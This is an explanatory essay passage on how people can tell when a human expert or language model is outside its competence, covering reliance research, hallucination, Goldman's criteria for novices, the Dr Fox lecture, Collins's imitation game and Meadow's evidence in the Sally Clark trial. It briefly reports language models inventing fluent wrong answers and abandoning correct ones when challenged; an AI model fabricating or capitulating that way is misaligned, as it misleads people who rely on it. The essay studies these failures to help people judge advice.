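# Recognising when an advisor, human or language model, is outside its competence

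## Competence, confidence and reliance on advice

People settle many questions by asking someone who knows more than they do. Patients ask doctors, courts call expert witnesses, governments commission forecasts, and more and more people now put similar questions to a language model, a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that answers in ordinary prose. All of these advisors have limits to their knowledge, but those limits are hard to recognise because advisors often sound the same when they answer questions beyond their knowledge, and the people asking usually need advice because they could not work out the answer alone.

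Research on this problem is older than AI. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework behind much of it, in which a "judge" receives advice from an "advisor" and decides what to do with it. An advisor here is any person or language model whose answer someone else uses to make a decision.

### What the terms mean

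An advisor's domain of competence is the set of questions on which its answers are reliable enough for the use someone makes of them, so the required reliability varies with the use. Suppose that acting on a right answer gains 1 unit and acting on a wrong one loses *L* units. If the answer is right with probability *p*, acting on it gains *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) uses this arithmetic to work out when a language model should answer and when it should admit ignorance, and it applies equally to a person deciding whether to act on advice. If a mistake loses as much as a success gains, the threshold is 50%. If it loses three times as much, the threshold is 75%, and at nine times it is 90%. An advisor who is right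 80% of the time may therefore be competent enough for choosing a restaurant but not for setting a drug dose.

A novice in a field is someone who cannot judge an answer in it on its merits, however skilled they are elsewhere. A surgeon, for example, is a novice in tax law. Most of the experimental evidence on AI advice concerns people in roughly this position. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and classed the participants in 20 of them as novices. Philosophers have long disputed whether a novice can tell a good advisor from a bad one.

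Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Both terms describe what people do, regardless of what they feel. Raees and Papangelis therefore distinguish reliance from trust, since someone may distrust a system and still have to use it.

Judging reliance by results alone can be unfair to the user. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, discuss an example from Fok and Weld in which a person who is right 60% of the time has an AI advisor that is right 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure and follows the AI in the one case in 100,000 where it is wrong. Judged by the outcome, this is over-reliance, but following the AI was obviously sensible. Users deserve criticism for following wrong advice only if they missed a warning that they could have seen.

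### Why the error rate is not enough

Calibration and discrimination are two properties of an advisor's confidence that are easily confused. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If an advisor is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers given at 70% confidence are right. Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. An advisor who answers 100 questions, gets 80 right and states 80% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but those confidence ratings are no help in finding the 20 mistakes.

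The user can also have or lack discrimination. For example, a user lacks it if they know that 20 of the same 100 answers are wrong but have no idea which.

| What the user does | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts all 100 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects 20 at random | about 64 | about 16 | about 16 | about 4 |
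| Rejects 20, of which half are wrong | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Rejects exactly the wrong ones | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

If an advisor is right on 80 of 100 questions, a user who rejects 20 answers at random avoids about four errors and discards about 16 correct answers. Rejecting more at random does not help, because about 20% of the remaining answers are still wrong. If the questions are yes-or-no, so that rejecting one answer means adopting the other, rejecting 20 at random leaves the user right on about 68 questions, compared with 80 from accepting every answer. To improve on that 80, the user has to reject wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. On yes-or-no questions, at least half of the rejected answers have to be wrong for the user to do as well as by accepting them all.

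People are slightly better than chance at choosing which advice to reject. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people who had some experience of buying or assessing used cars, but were not dealers, judged whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. Each had advice from an AI system, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time. Participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. Rejecting advice at random at the same overall rate, 30.5%, would have given about 22.9% and 7.6%, so participants caught about two more errors per hundred answers than chance. But they also rejected so much good advice that they got only about 64% of answers right, when always agreeing with the AI would have got them 75%.

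More information did not solve this problem, because it made the advice more persuasive whether it was right or wrong. Participants who also saw the AI's separate verdicts from the photographs and from the technical specifications accepted right advice 74.7% of the time, compared with 69.8% for the others, but overrode wrong advice only 35.8% of the time, compared with 41.9%.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, found much the same weakness in ten datasets with over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as identifying skin cancer and fake videos. They used signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, to measure how well people tell good advice from bad separately from how willing they are to take it. When the AI disagreed with a person's first judgement, people switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if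 it was wrong. The standard measure of discrimination, *d*′, is the distance between those two rates on a normal curve, in standard deviations. Here it is about 0.43, where zero would mean no discrimination. Someone at that level, shown one right and one wrong piece of advice together, would pick the right one about 62% of the time.

Resolving to "trust AI more" or "trust AI less" changes only how willing people are to accept its advice, though that can still be worth doing. In one of the ten datasets, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. They scored 51% unaided and the AI scored 87%, so accepting more of its advice would have helped them a good deal, but it would not have helped them identify the 13% of reviews it got wrong.

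### How a language model arrives at a reply

Engineers first train a language model on a huge body of text, adjusting its internal numbers, or parameters, until it predicts well which word comes next. Further training then turns this predictor into something that behaves like a helpful assistant. When a user sends a message, the program computes how likely each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. (Strictly, the unit is a token, which may be only part of a word.)

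The model's context is all the text it can draw on when it writes its next reply, including the user's messages, any documents or search results, instructions the software inserted beforehand, and the model's own earlier replies. *Context windows*, a developer guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compares it to working memory. Anthropic's lesson *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* explains that the information a model can use in answering comes either from training or from the context. The lesson adds that the software sends the whole conversation again at every turn, so a mistake in the second reply is part of the input to the third.

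A language model that generates text by predicting the next word may give no sign that it lacks the information to answer a question, because some next word is always the most likely, whether or not the training text contained the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models what "PGGB" stands for. The models gave three fluent but incorrect expansions: a statistical term, an investment fund and a group-buying scheme.

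They give two reasons for such behaviour. One is statistical. Models learn things that follow a pattern, such as spelling, and facts that recur, such as the capitals of countries, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. They prove, under simplified assumptions, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, then after the first stage of training a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. The other reason is how developers grade models. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help the score. On one test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got more than three quarters of its answers wrong but still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

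OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain, and some models have an internal mechanism for doing so. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku that was on by default and led the model to reply that it lacked the information. A question about the basketball player Michael Jordan activated a "known entity" signal, which switched the circuit off. A question about the unknown Michael Batkin left it on, and the model declined. But a name that was merely familiar could also switch the circuit off, and then the model made something up. The warning could therefore fail on half-familiar subjects, which is probably where a user would least expect trouble.

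Knowing a lot and recognising one's own ignorance are also separate abilities. The test in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) penalises wrong answers but not refusals. In the current results, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 answers the most questions correctly, at 79%. Its net score of 67 implies that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is more than half of those it does not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon answers wrongly on only 4% of the questions it does not get right, the lowest rate of any model. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%.

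### What a human expert brings along

Human experts bluff too, but a novice can inspect their training and the subject named in their professional title without knowing the field, and their colleagues may notice when they stray outside it. A patient who knows no medicine can still see that a cardiologist is the wrong person to ask about teeth. Berger and colleagues note that a person, unlike an algorithm, can also be held legally responsible for advice. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) adds that people learn the value of admitting uncertainty outside school, often through painful experience, whereas language models are tested as if in an exam throughout their development.

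These markers can mislead, since a title in one field can lend weight to opinions in another. A language model has no comparable markers. It answers questions on tax, dosage and medieval poetry in the same prose, and Ibrahim and colleagues warn of an "illusion of universal competence". The model can also reproduce an expert's citations, orderly structure and assertive phrasing, so the cues people use to recognise expertise can be present even when the knowledge is missing. Past success is also a weak guide, because people are poor at predicting a model's performance in one area from its performance in another.

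### What to do once doubt arises

A user who suspects that an advisor is outside its competence can check the answer, replace the advisor, reset the context if the advisor is a language model, or suspend judgement.

**Checking** means testing the answer against something other than the advisor's word. The effort this takes varies greatly. Passi and colleagues give an example from Fok and Weld, in which a user asks an AI whether a maze has a way through. If the AI just says "yes", the user still has to solve the maze, but if it draws a line from entrance to exit, the user can confirm the answer at a glance. Asking "Are you sure?" is a poor substitute for checking, because language models often apologise and abandon a correct answer.

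**Replacing the advisor** means taking the question to someone else, preferably someone who has not heard the first answer. Berger and colleagues tested this on their ten datasets. A person and an AI judged each case separately, and if they disagreed, a second person, also without AI advice, broke the tie. This did better than giving people AI advice directly on all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points, though it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. It also needs people who can do the task. On the hotel reviews, where unaided people performed close to chance, several versions of AI advice with explanations did better than this method. A novice who wants to replace an advisor therefore still has to work out who is competent.

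**Resetting the context** means starting a new conversation, so that the earlier text no longer affects the model. It has no real human counterpart. A reset can remove an early error that later replies built on, or a wrong suggestion from the user. It can also help when a conversation has grown long, since Anthropic reports that accuracy and recall decline as the context grows. But the parameters stay the same, so a fact the model never learned will still be missing. The reset may also be incomplete, because some products save notes from one conversation and insert them at the start of the next.

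**Suspending judgement** means declining to answer because one does not know enough. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, following all 100 answers in the earlier example yields 80 − 180 = −100, so the user would do better to ignore the advisor. But the user then loses the benefit of the 80 right answers, and some decisions cannot wait.

Choosing among these depends on what went wrong. For any piece of failed advice, this means asking where the advisor's competence ended, what signs of this were available at the time, and what someone had to know to read them. With "PGGB", competence ended at an abbreviation that none of the three models could expand correctly. Any single reply gave little sign of this, but the three together did, because they had nothing in common. Someone who knew nothing about the subject could have noticed this by asking more than one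 model.

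## Can a non-expert tell who knows? Plato's doctor and Goldman's two experts

Someone who gets three different answers to "PGGB" can see that at least two of them are wrong, but still has to work out whom to ask instead. Philosophers have wondered since antiquity whether an outsider to a field can pick out the people who know it. Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927) contains an argument that this is impossible, and much of the modern debate is about whether that argument has a gap.

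### Only a doctor can examine a doctor

In the dialogue, Socrates and Critias try to define temperance, a Greek virtue close to self-control and self-knowledge. Critias proposes that it is a "science of science", a knowledge of what knowledge is and of when it is missing. People who had it could see who knew what, leave each matter to those who understood it, and live without error. Socrates doubts that it could do this, and tests the idea by asking whether it would let someone tell a true doctor from a false one.

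Socrates argues that people know health through medicine, harmony through music and building through the builder's art. Someone who understands only knowledge in general might recognise that a stranger knows something, but could not tell what. To find out whether the stranger knows medicine, an examiner has to ask about health and disease, the subjects that make medicine a distinct science, and then judge whether the stranger's statements are true and treatments are right. Critias agrees that nobody could judge either without knowing medicine. It follows that only a doctor can tell a doctor from someone who does not understand medicine but "pretends or thinks he does".

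The words "or thinks he does" extend the argument from impostors to honest advisors who don't realise they have gone beyond what they know. Socrates concedes to outsiders only that understanding what knowledge is may help people question others about subjects they have already studied.

The dialogue also opens with a false doctor. In Tsouna's more recent translation, *Charmides, or On Temperance* (2022), Critias suggests that Socrates pretend to know a cure for young Charmides' headaches. Socrates describes a leaf that works only with a charm, which he says he learnt from a Thracian doctor, and Charmides offers to write the charm down. Charmides has heard his friends talk about Socrates and remembers seeing him with Critias, so he is relying on reputation and an introduction. Later Socrates tells him to consider whether a claim is true rather than who made it. That is good advice in philosophy,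 where Charmides can follow the reasoning, but patients who need a doctor usually cannot follow the medical reasoning.

Critias probably agrees too quickly that only a doctor can judge a doctor's treatments. A patient may be unable to tell whether a doctor chose a treatment for good reasons, but can often tell whether it worked.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

In *Experts*, the American philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) cites this passage and asks a narrower question. If two people who claim expertise contradict each other, can a novice with no time to study the subject have good reason to believe one more than the other? Goldman was answering John Hardwig, who had called a layperson's trust in experts blind. He compares the novice to a juror who did not see the crime but can find out whether a witness was at the scene and how good the witness's eyesight is. He looks for similar checks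 on experts and discusses five: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and track record.

A novice who hears both experts argue usually cannot judge their premises. Goldman calls statements that only experts in the field can assess esoteric, and those that outsiders can assess exoteric. But if one expert rebuts every point and the other leaves objections unanswered, a likely explanation is that the first knows more. To use this evidence, the novice has to tell whether a reply answers an objection or changes the subject, which takes some grasp of the field. Quick and polished answers are a weaker sign because, as Goldman notes, skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them too. An expert who moves to an unfamiliar question keeps this skill in argument, so the objections have to come from someone who knows that question well. A person consulting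 a single advisor has nobody to raise them.

Other experts can settle the matter if their opinions are independent. Suppose that a claim *H* is as likely to be true as false, and that expert X then endorses it. The novice should multiply the odds on *H* by this ratio:

P(X believes *H*, if *H* is true) / P(X believes *H*, if *H* is false)

If X is right 80% of the time, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the odds become 4 to 1, or 80%. If a second expert, Y, agrees, the novice multiplies again:

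P(Y agrees with X, if *H* is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if *H* is false)

If Y is also right 80% of the time and works independently of X, this ratio is 4 as well, and the odds rise to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If Y is instead a disciple who believes whatever X believes, Y agrees whether X is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1, however many disciples join in. Goldman shows that this can hold even if Y doesn't always follow X. Y might echo X only 40% of the time and still add nothing, provided that Y is as likely to echo X's errors as X's truths. If Y copies X half the time and otherwise works alone, the ratio falls in between, at 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which gives odds of 6 to 1, or about 86%.

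The novice therefore has to know how the second expert came to agree. Y's agreement adds something if Y ran a separate experiment, or examined X's reasons, looked for objections and found that the objections failed. Goldman thinks that a novice may often presume some independence among scientists, since they have reason to criticise one another, but people in one field have often learned from the same teachers. Language models that learned from much the same text raise a similar difficulty. Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle does seem to have exceptions. If a follower compared several leaders before choosing one, and is good at choosing, the choice gives the novice some evidence about that leader, even if the follower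 now repeats everything the leader says. When an expert moves to an unfamiliar question, the novice also has to know whose agreement to count, because colleagues from the expert's old field may agree out of respect, while the people who have studied the new question work in other fields.

Credentials are another form of expert agreement, because a degree or licence means that other experts once judged its holder competent. The novice has to know which institutions are serious, which is fairly easy to look up, and which questions the qualification covers, which can be much harder. A novice who doesn't know what it covers will find it just as impressive when the expert answers a question outside their field.

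An expert's interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. This difference gives a reader who knows no oncology a reason to look at who paid, although it does not show which studies were wrong, since companies may prefer to fund research on drugs they expect to do well. Checking interests does little to catch honest overreach, because an expert who sincerely misjudges an unfamiliar question may have nothing to gain from the mistake. It also fails if everyone in a field shares the same interest, for example in making its results sound stronger to funders.

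Goldman suggests that track records may be the best evidence. They seem to raise Plato's problem again, since a novice who cannot judge an expert's present answers could not have judged the past ones either. Goldman answers that a statement can be esoteric (only experts can judge it) at one time and exoteric (novices can judge it too) at another. In 2001 only someone with astronomical knowledge could say whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe, New Mexico, on 22 April 2130. On that day, anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must have a method that other people lack, and a novice can conclude this without knowing what the method is. Similarly, a driver who could never have found a car's fault can tell that the car starts after the repair.

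Luck is a poor explanation for an expert's success when there are many possible answers. A person guessing at yes-or-no questions gets five in a row right about once in 32 attempts, but a doctor choosing among tens of thousands of medicines would seldom pick the right one by chance. Many patients recover without treatment, so Goldman specifies that the treated system should recover faster than untreated ones. Once novices have verified a few experts in this way, those experts can train and vouch for others. Credentials and agreement among experts can then count as evidence because they rest on earlier track records.

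This is a real but narrow gap in Plato's argument. A track record covers the questions the expert has already answered, so a hundred correct eclipse predictions are no evidence that an astronomer is right about nutrition. The result may also come too late for the decision, as when someone needs to know today about an eclipse predicted for 2130. Goldman adds that jurors cannot collect the records of the witnesses in front of them. He describes his conclusion as "decidedly mixed".

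### The Dr Fox lecture

In an experiment published in 1973, Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly gave audiences almost none of this evidence and falsified some of what they did give. According to the statistics magazine *Significance*, psychiatrists and psychologists at a training conference heard a lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". The speaker was Michael Fox, an actor who knew nothing about game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. He was presented as Dr Myron L. Fox of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour. His talk borrowed phrases from a *Scientific American* article but left out the reasoning that connected them.

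Knight (1977), in *The Dr. Fox Effect*, adds that the researchers had deliberately put contradictions, errors of logic and meaningless references to unrelated topics into the script, and had planned the question period in the same way. Three separate audiences evaluated the lecture, and in each, favourable responses outnumbered unfavourable ones and nobody detected the hoax. At the conference, according to Significance, everyone who filled in the questionnaire said that Dr Fox had stimulated their thinking, 90% said that he had organised his material well, and 90% said that he had presented it in an interesting way.

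The audience had only the speaker's title and performance to judge by, with no opponent to raise objections and no record to consult. The most useful check, a telephone call to the college, required no game theory and could have exposed the false credentials, but nobody had a reason to make it. In principle, anyone could also have noticed the contradictions, though these are hard to hear in unfamiliar vocabulary.

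Later experiments varied content and delivery separately. Discover's *Boys and girls, please open your textbooks to page 69* reproduces the summary of one in which 207 students rated a lecture and then took a 26-question test on it. Students gave higher ratings to lectures that covered more when the delivery was dull, but not when it was highly engaging. Knight reports that Williams and Ware found the same pattern in 1976, using three levels of content, two styles of delivery and two levels of motivation. But the 207 students also scored higher on the test after the engaging lectures, so they had some reason to prefer them.

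The Dr Fox lecture is usually taken to show that a good performer can make people believe they have learned something, but that conclusion is probably too strong. In *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, Peer and Babad repeated the study in 2014 with the original video and added a question about learning. *Reevaluating 'Dr. Fox Effect,' Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson* (Kurtz, 2014) reports that viewers again enjoyed the lecture but did not believe they had learned anything. The 1973 answers about stimulation, organisation and interest are compatible with this. So audiences are a little more discerning than the original experiment suggests, at least when someone asks them whether they learned anything. Their answer is still not enough to identify an impostor, because a listener can also learn nothing from a genuine expert whose lecture is too advanced for the audience.

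### Real experts on the wrong question

Dr Fox had no relevant expertise. Novices face a harder problem with people whose expertise is real but belongs to another subject. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) uses the title phrase for experts in one field passing judgement in another where they lack competence. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against atomic weapons, and later claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. Medical researchers tested the treatments and concluded that they did not work. Pauling accused the researchers of fraud and careless science.

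Several of Goldman's five sources would have misled an observer in Pauling's case. He had outstanding credentials and a superb record in chemistry, and he was an energetic advocate. The other evidence counted against him. The medical establishment rejected his claims, manufacturers of vitamin C tablets were paying for his campaign, and the studies amounted to a track record on the question itself. An observer could use this evidence without much medical knowledge, but first had to see that the question belonged to medicine and not to chemistry, which is easy to miss when the treatment is a chemical. In court, a witness testifying as a doctor may move from medicine into statistics, and failing to notice the change can help to convict someone.

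Experts often fail to notice when they are outside their competence. Ballantyne says that expertise on a question requires enough of the relevant evidence and the skill to interpret it, and that people who lack these may not know what they are missing. He quotes Plato's *Apology*, in which Socrates finds that successful Athenian craftsmen thought themselves wise about other important matters because they were good at their crafts. Ballantyne adds that Socrates could expose them without judging matters outside his own competence, by drawing out contradictions in what they said. Goldman's list leaves out this check, and a patient questioner has a better chance of making it work than Dr Fox's listeners had.

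Ballantyne thinks that less obvious trespassing is common because so many questions need evidence or skills from more than one field. He calls these hybridised questions. The cause of the mass extinction that ended the Cretaceous period, for example, concerns palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers, and each of them may speak confidently about the whole question while being expert in only part of it. Ballantyne concludes that researchers should hold far fewer confident opinions, though he does not object to experts investigating hybridised questions.

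However, experts can legitimately judge some questions outside their specialty. A haematologist, a specialist in blood disorders, who is in charge of a patient's care might reject a cancer specialist's recommendation of a bone marrow transplant, knowing that the patient cannot absorb enough nutrition to get through one. The haematologist is overruling a specialist in another field, but is relying on medical knowledge that both doctors share and on knowing more about the patient. A family doctor who tells parents that vaccines do not cause autism is not an epidemiologist, but is still a sensible person to ask. A novice who distrusted every expert outside their official specialty would reject both doctors' judgments. To distinguish these cases from Pauling's, the novice would need to know how much the two fields have in common, which insiders usually know best.

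The economics writer Noah Smith argues in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, on his blog Noahpinion, that communities of experts largely certify one another, so a group can occupy a subject without having the competence it claims, which he calls epistemic squatting. His examples are string theorists who kept promising that experiments could test their theory, and the "freshwater" school of macroeconomics, whose members won Nobel prizes for models that in his view bore little resemblance to reality. He also credits an outsider, the journalist Zeynep Tufekci, with being right about masks early in the COVID-19 pandemic when public health authorities were wrong. Smith's judgements on these fields are open to dispute, but it is hard to deny that a recognised group of experts can lack the competence it claims. Goldman concedes this in a footnote about mental health professionals,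 citing Robyn Dawes's case that their expertise is scientifically very doubtful despite their credentials.

If Smith is right, a credential can fail even on the questions it officially covers. In chemistry, he distinguishes experts from cranks much as Goldman does, by whether they can predictably make useful things happen. He thinks literature, religion and philosophy have no comparable test.

### Does using the criteria take expertise?

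Neil Levy raises a more general objection in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024). He accepts that Goldman's five criteria are the right ones and that people use something like them. But he argues that novices lack the expertise to apply them well enough to settle a real controversy, so a novice who tries is doing something like trespassing.

In debates about climate change, Levy expects well-prepared debaters to outshine experts, unless the experts are also skilled debaters, so a novice who scores the exchange will tend to reward rhetoric. Relying on agreement looks more promising, since the consensus among climate scientists is easy to discover. But dissenters usually answer that the consensus is groupthink, so the novice again has to judge whether the scientists reached their views independently. That is difficult because scientists often have good reasons to depend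 on one another. They use colleagues' data, accept results from neighbouring fields and abandon lines of research that others have found fruitless. How much of this deference is healthy varies by specialty, and Levy thinks that only someone who knows the specialty can judge. Counting citations does not solve the problem, because a low count might mean that a dissenter's work is poor or that the mainstream is shutting the dissenter out.

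Levy thinks the criteria only extend trust that people already have. Someone who trusts the right institutions can use the criteria to find other reliable sources, but the same steps will lead someone who trusts the wrong institutions to worse sources. The criteria are least helpful to people who have no idea whom to believe.

This objection seems right about public controversies in which one side is working to look credible. It is less damaging where results are quick and plain to see. People can find out whether an eclipse happened without assessing the sociology of astronomy, and a driver can judge a mechanic by whether the car starts, without first trusting any institution of mechanics. But people seldom seek expert advice on questions they can so easily check themselves.

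### The gravitational-wave test

Levy's claim, like Plato's, implies that the less people know about a field, the worse they are at recognising its experts. The sociologist Harry Collins collected some direct evidence on this while trying to measure something else. Collins had studied the physicists who search for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space-time, since 1972. From the mid-1990s he spent about a decade travelling to almost all their conferences and talking physics with them. He could not do their calculations, contribute to their papers or help build their detectors, but he found that he could take part competently in technical conversation.

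In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016), who is not a physicist, tested whether gravitational-wave physicists could tell his answers from a colleague's. One physicist in the field set seven technical questions, and Collins and a second physicist answered them in writing. Nine others in the field then read both sets of answers and tried to identify Collins's. Seven could not tell, and two picked Collins as the real physicist.

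Collins calls what he had "interactional expertise", a command of a field's language gained through long conversation with its practitioners. Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work oneself. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) distinguish practising something from understanding the practice, and argue that talk alone can teach the understanding. They also offer what they call a bold conjecture, that in principle no test using only language could separate the best interactional experts from practitioners. A test with nine judges and one physicist's questions is certainly not enough to prove this, and they admit that proof is hard because one would have to show that the people who passed had learned purely from talk.

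The distinction matters because Collins and the actor had superficially similar achievements, since both answered questions about a subject in which they could not do research. But Fox's answers satisfied people who knew no game theory, while Collins's satisfied specialists, and by Plato's standard only questioning by specialists is a real examination. Collins was also a competent advisor, within limits. He could not have designed a mirror for a detector, but he thought that someone in his position could make reasonable technical judgements, as managers of scientific projects do. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (Collins, Evans and colleagues, 2006) adds peer reviewers and specialist journalists as further examples.

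Collins repeated the test in 2015, when he had been attending only about one meeting a year and suspected his knowledge had faded. Nine people each answered eight new questions: three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, two social scientists who knew his work, and Collins himself. Several groups marked the 72 answers in random order, scoring each from 1 ("does not know GW physics") to 4 ("knows GW physics"), so the highest possible total for each person was 32. The table shows the average totals Collins reported. The last row subtracts the social scientists' score from the gravitational-wave physicists', as a rough measure of how well each group of markers told experts from non-experts.

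| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by Collins | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew his work | Marked by 2 physicists from other specialties | Marked by 2 other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 23 | 27 | 22 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 28 | 27 | 18 | 20 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 13 | 23 | 18 | 17 |
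| Social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 11 | 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Gap between experts and social scientists | 10 | 12 | 7 | 4 | 0 |

The social scientists with no connection to the field gave everyone between 17 and 20 and could not tell specialists from their own colleagues, as Plato would have predicted. Two social scientists who had picked up something about the subject from Collins's work did better, with a gap of 7. That was more than the gap for the two physicists from other specialties, whose individual gaps were 7 and 0. With two markers in a group, these differences could easily be due to chance, but they suggest that a modest acquaintance with the particular field may help more than extensive training in a neighbouring one. The astronomers' own answers also fit this pattern. They worked alongside gravitational-wave physicists, and one had read papers in the field for review committees,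 but the specialists scored them only 2 points above the social scientists.

One question asked which sources of noise a detector would escape by being underground. Collins gave himself a high mark because he thought he was right and the physicists were wrong. He had in mind small changes in gravity from moving air, which had been the accepted concern about ten years earlier. Physicists had since found that effect to be small and had come to worry about ripples in the ground. Collins was now outside his competence because the field had changed, but his outdated answer still felt like knowledge to him. The sign available to him was that three specialists disagreed with him, and he had to make a lot of inquiries to find out why.

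By 2015 Collins had also lost much of his sense of which colleagues to take seriously, which he considered harder to replace. He calls this knowledge domain-specific discrimination. Physicists had used it in 1996, when Joe Weber, who had claimed decades earlier to have detected gravitational waves, published a paper linking his old results to gamma-ray bursts. Collins asked around and discovered that nobody else had read it, because physicists had stopped believing Weber. Outsiders could not have seen why the paper was ignored. By Collins's account, it looked to them like a potential Nobel prize, and in 2015 it still passed the automatic screening of a physics preprint server. In emails from the first two days after a possible detection, Collins found 45 senders, of whom he roughly knew 20. He estimates that he would have known 40 a few years earlier.

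### What a novice can still use

Plato's argument holds when a novice judges an expert's answers on their merits, and the marks from 2015 support it. A novice can still judge an expert by results, provided they come in time and concern the same kind of question as the new one. A novice can also check whether a credential is genuine, who is paying the advisor and whether the advisor's statements contradict one another. These checks will catch some frauds, but an honest expert answering outside their competence could pass all of them.

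In that case, it helps most to establish what kind of question it is and who works on it. With Pauling, that was enough to direct attention to the medical studies. When the novice cannot work this out, an intermediary may be able to, such as a specialist journalist or a family doctor who spends time with the relevant experts and knows whom they listen to. The novice still has to choose the intermediary, so Levy's regress remains, but it becomes easier to manage because people can use the same intermediary many times and see how the advice turns out.

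## Expert witnesses who left their field: the trials of Sally Clark and Alex Pabon

English criminal courts have ways of helping a jury that cannot judge an expert's evidence itself. Each side can call its own experts and cross-examine the other side's, the judge decides which evidence the jury may hear, and an appeal court can review the verdict. Even so, in two well-known trials an expert gave evidence outside his competence and the jury convicted. At Sally Clark's trial in 1999, the paediatrician Sir Roy Meadow gave evidence about probability, apparently without realising that he had left his field. At Alex Pabon's trial in 2016, the banking consultant Saul Haydon Rowe gave evidence about a kind of trading he had never done, and he knew that it was outside his field.

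### One in 73 million

Clark, a solicitor from Cheshire, lost her 11-week-old son Christopher in December 1996 and her 8-week-old son Harry in January 1998. The pathologist Alan Williams first attributed Christopher's death to a lung infection, but changed his mind after Harry died, and the prosecution charged Clark with murdering both. The Court of Appeal's *Clark, R v* (2003) shows that the doctors at her trial disagreed widely. Even two of the prosecution's own experts would have recorded the cause of each death as "unascertained".

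Meadow told the jury that neither death was natural, which was a medical opinion in his own field. Prosecuting counsel then asked him about a forthcoming study of sudden infant deaths, for which he was writing the preface. Sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), or cot death, is the diagnosis when doctors can find no cause for a baby's death. The study gave a risk of 1 in 8,543 for families like the Clarks, who had none of three risk factors: a smoker in the household, no wage earner, and a mother under 27 having a second or later child. Meadow agreed that this was the risk of one cot death, and multiplied it by itself to get about 1 in 73 million for two. He said that two such deaths in one family would happen about once a century, given some 700,000 births a year in England, Wales and Scotland. He compared this to winning a bet on an 80-to-1 horse in the Grand National four years running.

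The chance of two cot deaths in a family is the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given that the first has happened. Squaring 1 in 8,543 is therefore correct only if the two deaths are independent, meaning that knowing about the first would not change our estimate of the second child's risk. Race results for different horses in different years are roughly independent, but brothers share parents, genes and a home. In *Sally Clark Appeal*, a written statement about the case, the statistician Philip Dawid calls independence an extreme assumption that needs justification. The study included a warning that its figures left out other factors that might run in families, but the jury saw only its table of risks.

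According to Community Care's *Expert confounds Meadow’s maths*, Colin Aitken, a professor of forensic statistics, later told the General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, that a cot death was eight times as likely in a family that had already had one. That alone changes 1 in 73 million to about 1 in 9 million. The rate for a single cot death, used to calculate the 1 in 73 million, was also uncertain. Dawid guessed that it might rest on as few as four cot deaths in families with none of the risk factors. If so, the true rate could easily be three times as high, or about 1 in 3,000.

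| Risk of a first cot death | Risk of a second after a first | Risk of both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8,543 | 1 in 8,543 | about 1 in 73 million |
| 1 in 8,543 | 1 in 1,068 (eight times likelier) | about 1 in 9 million |
| 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 9 million |
| 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 375 (eight times likelier) | about 1 in 1.1 million |

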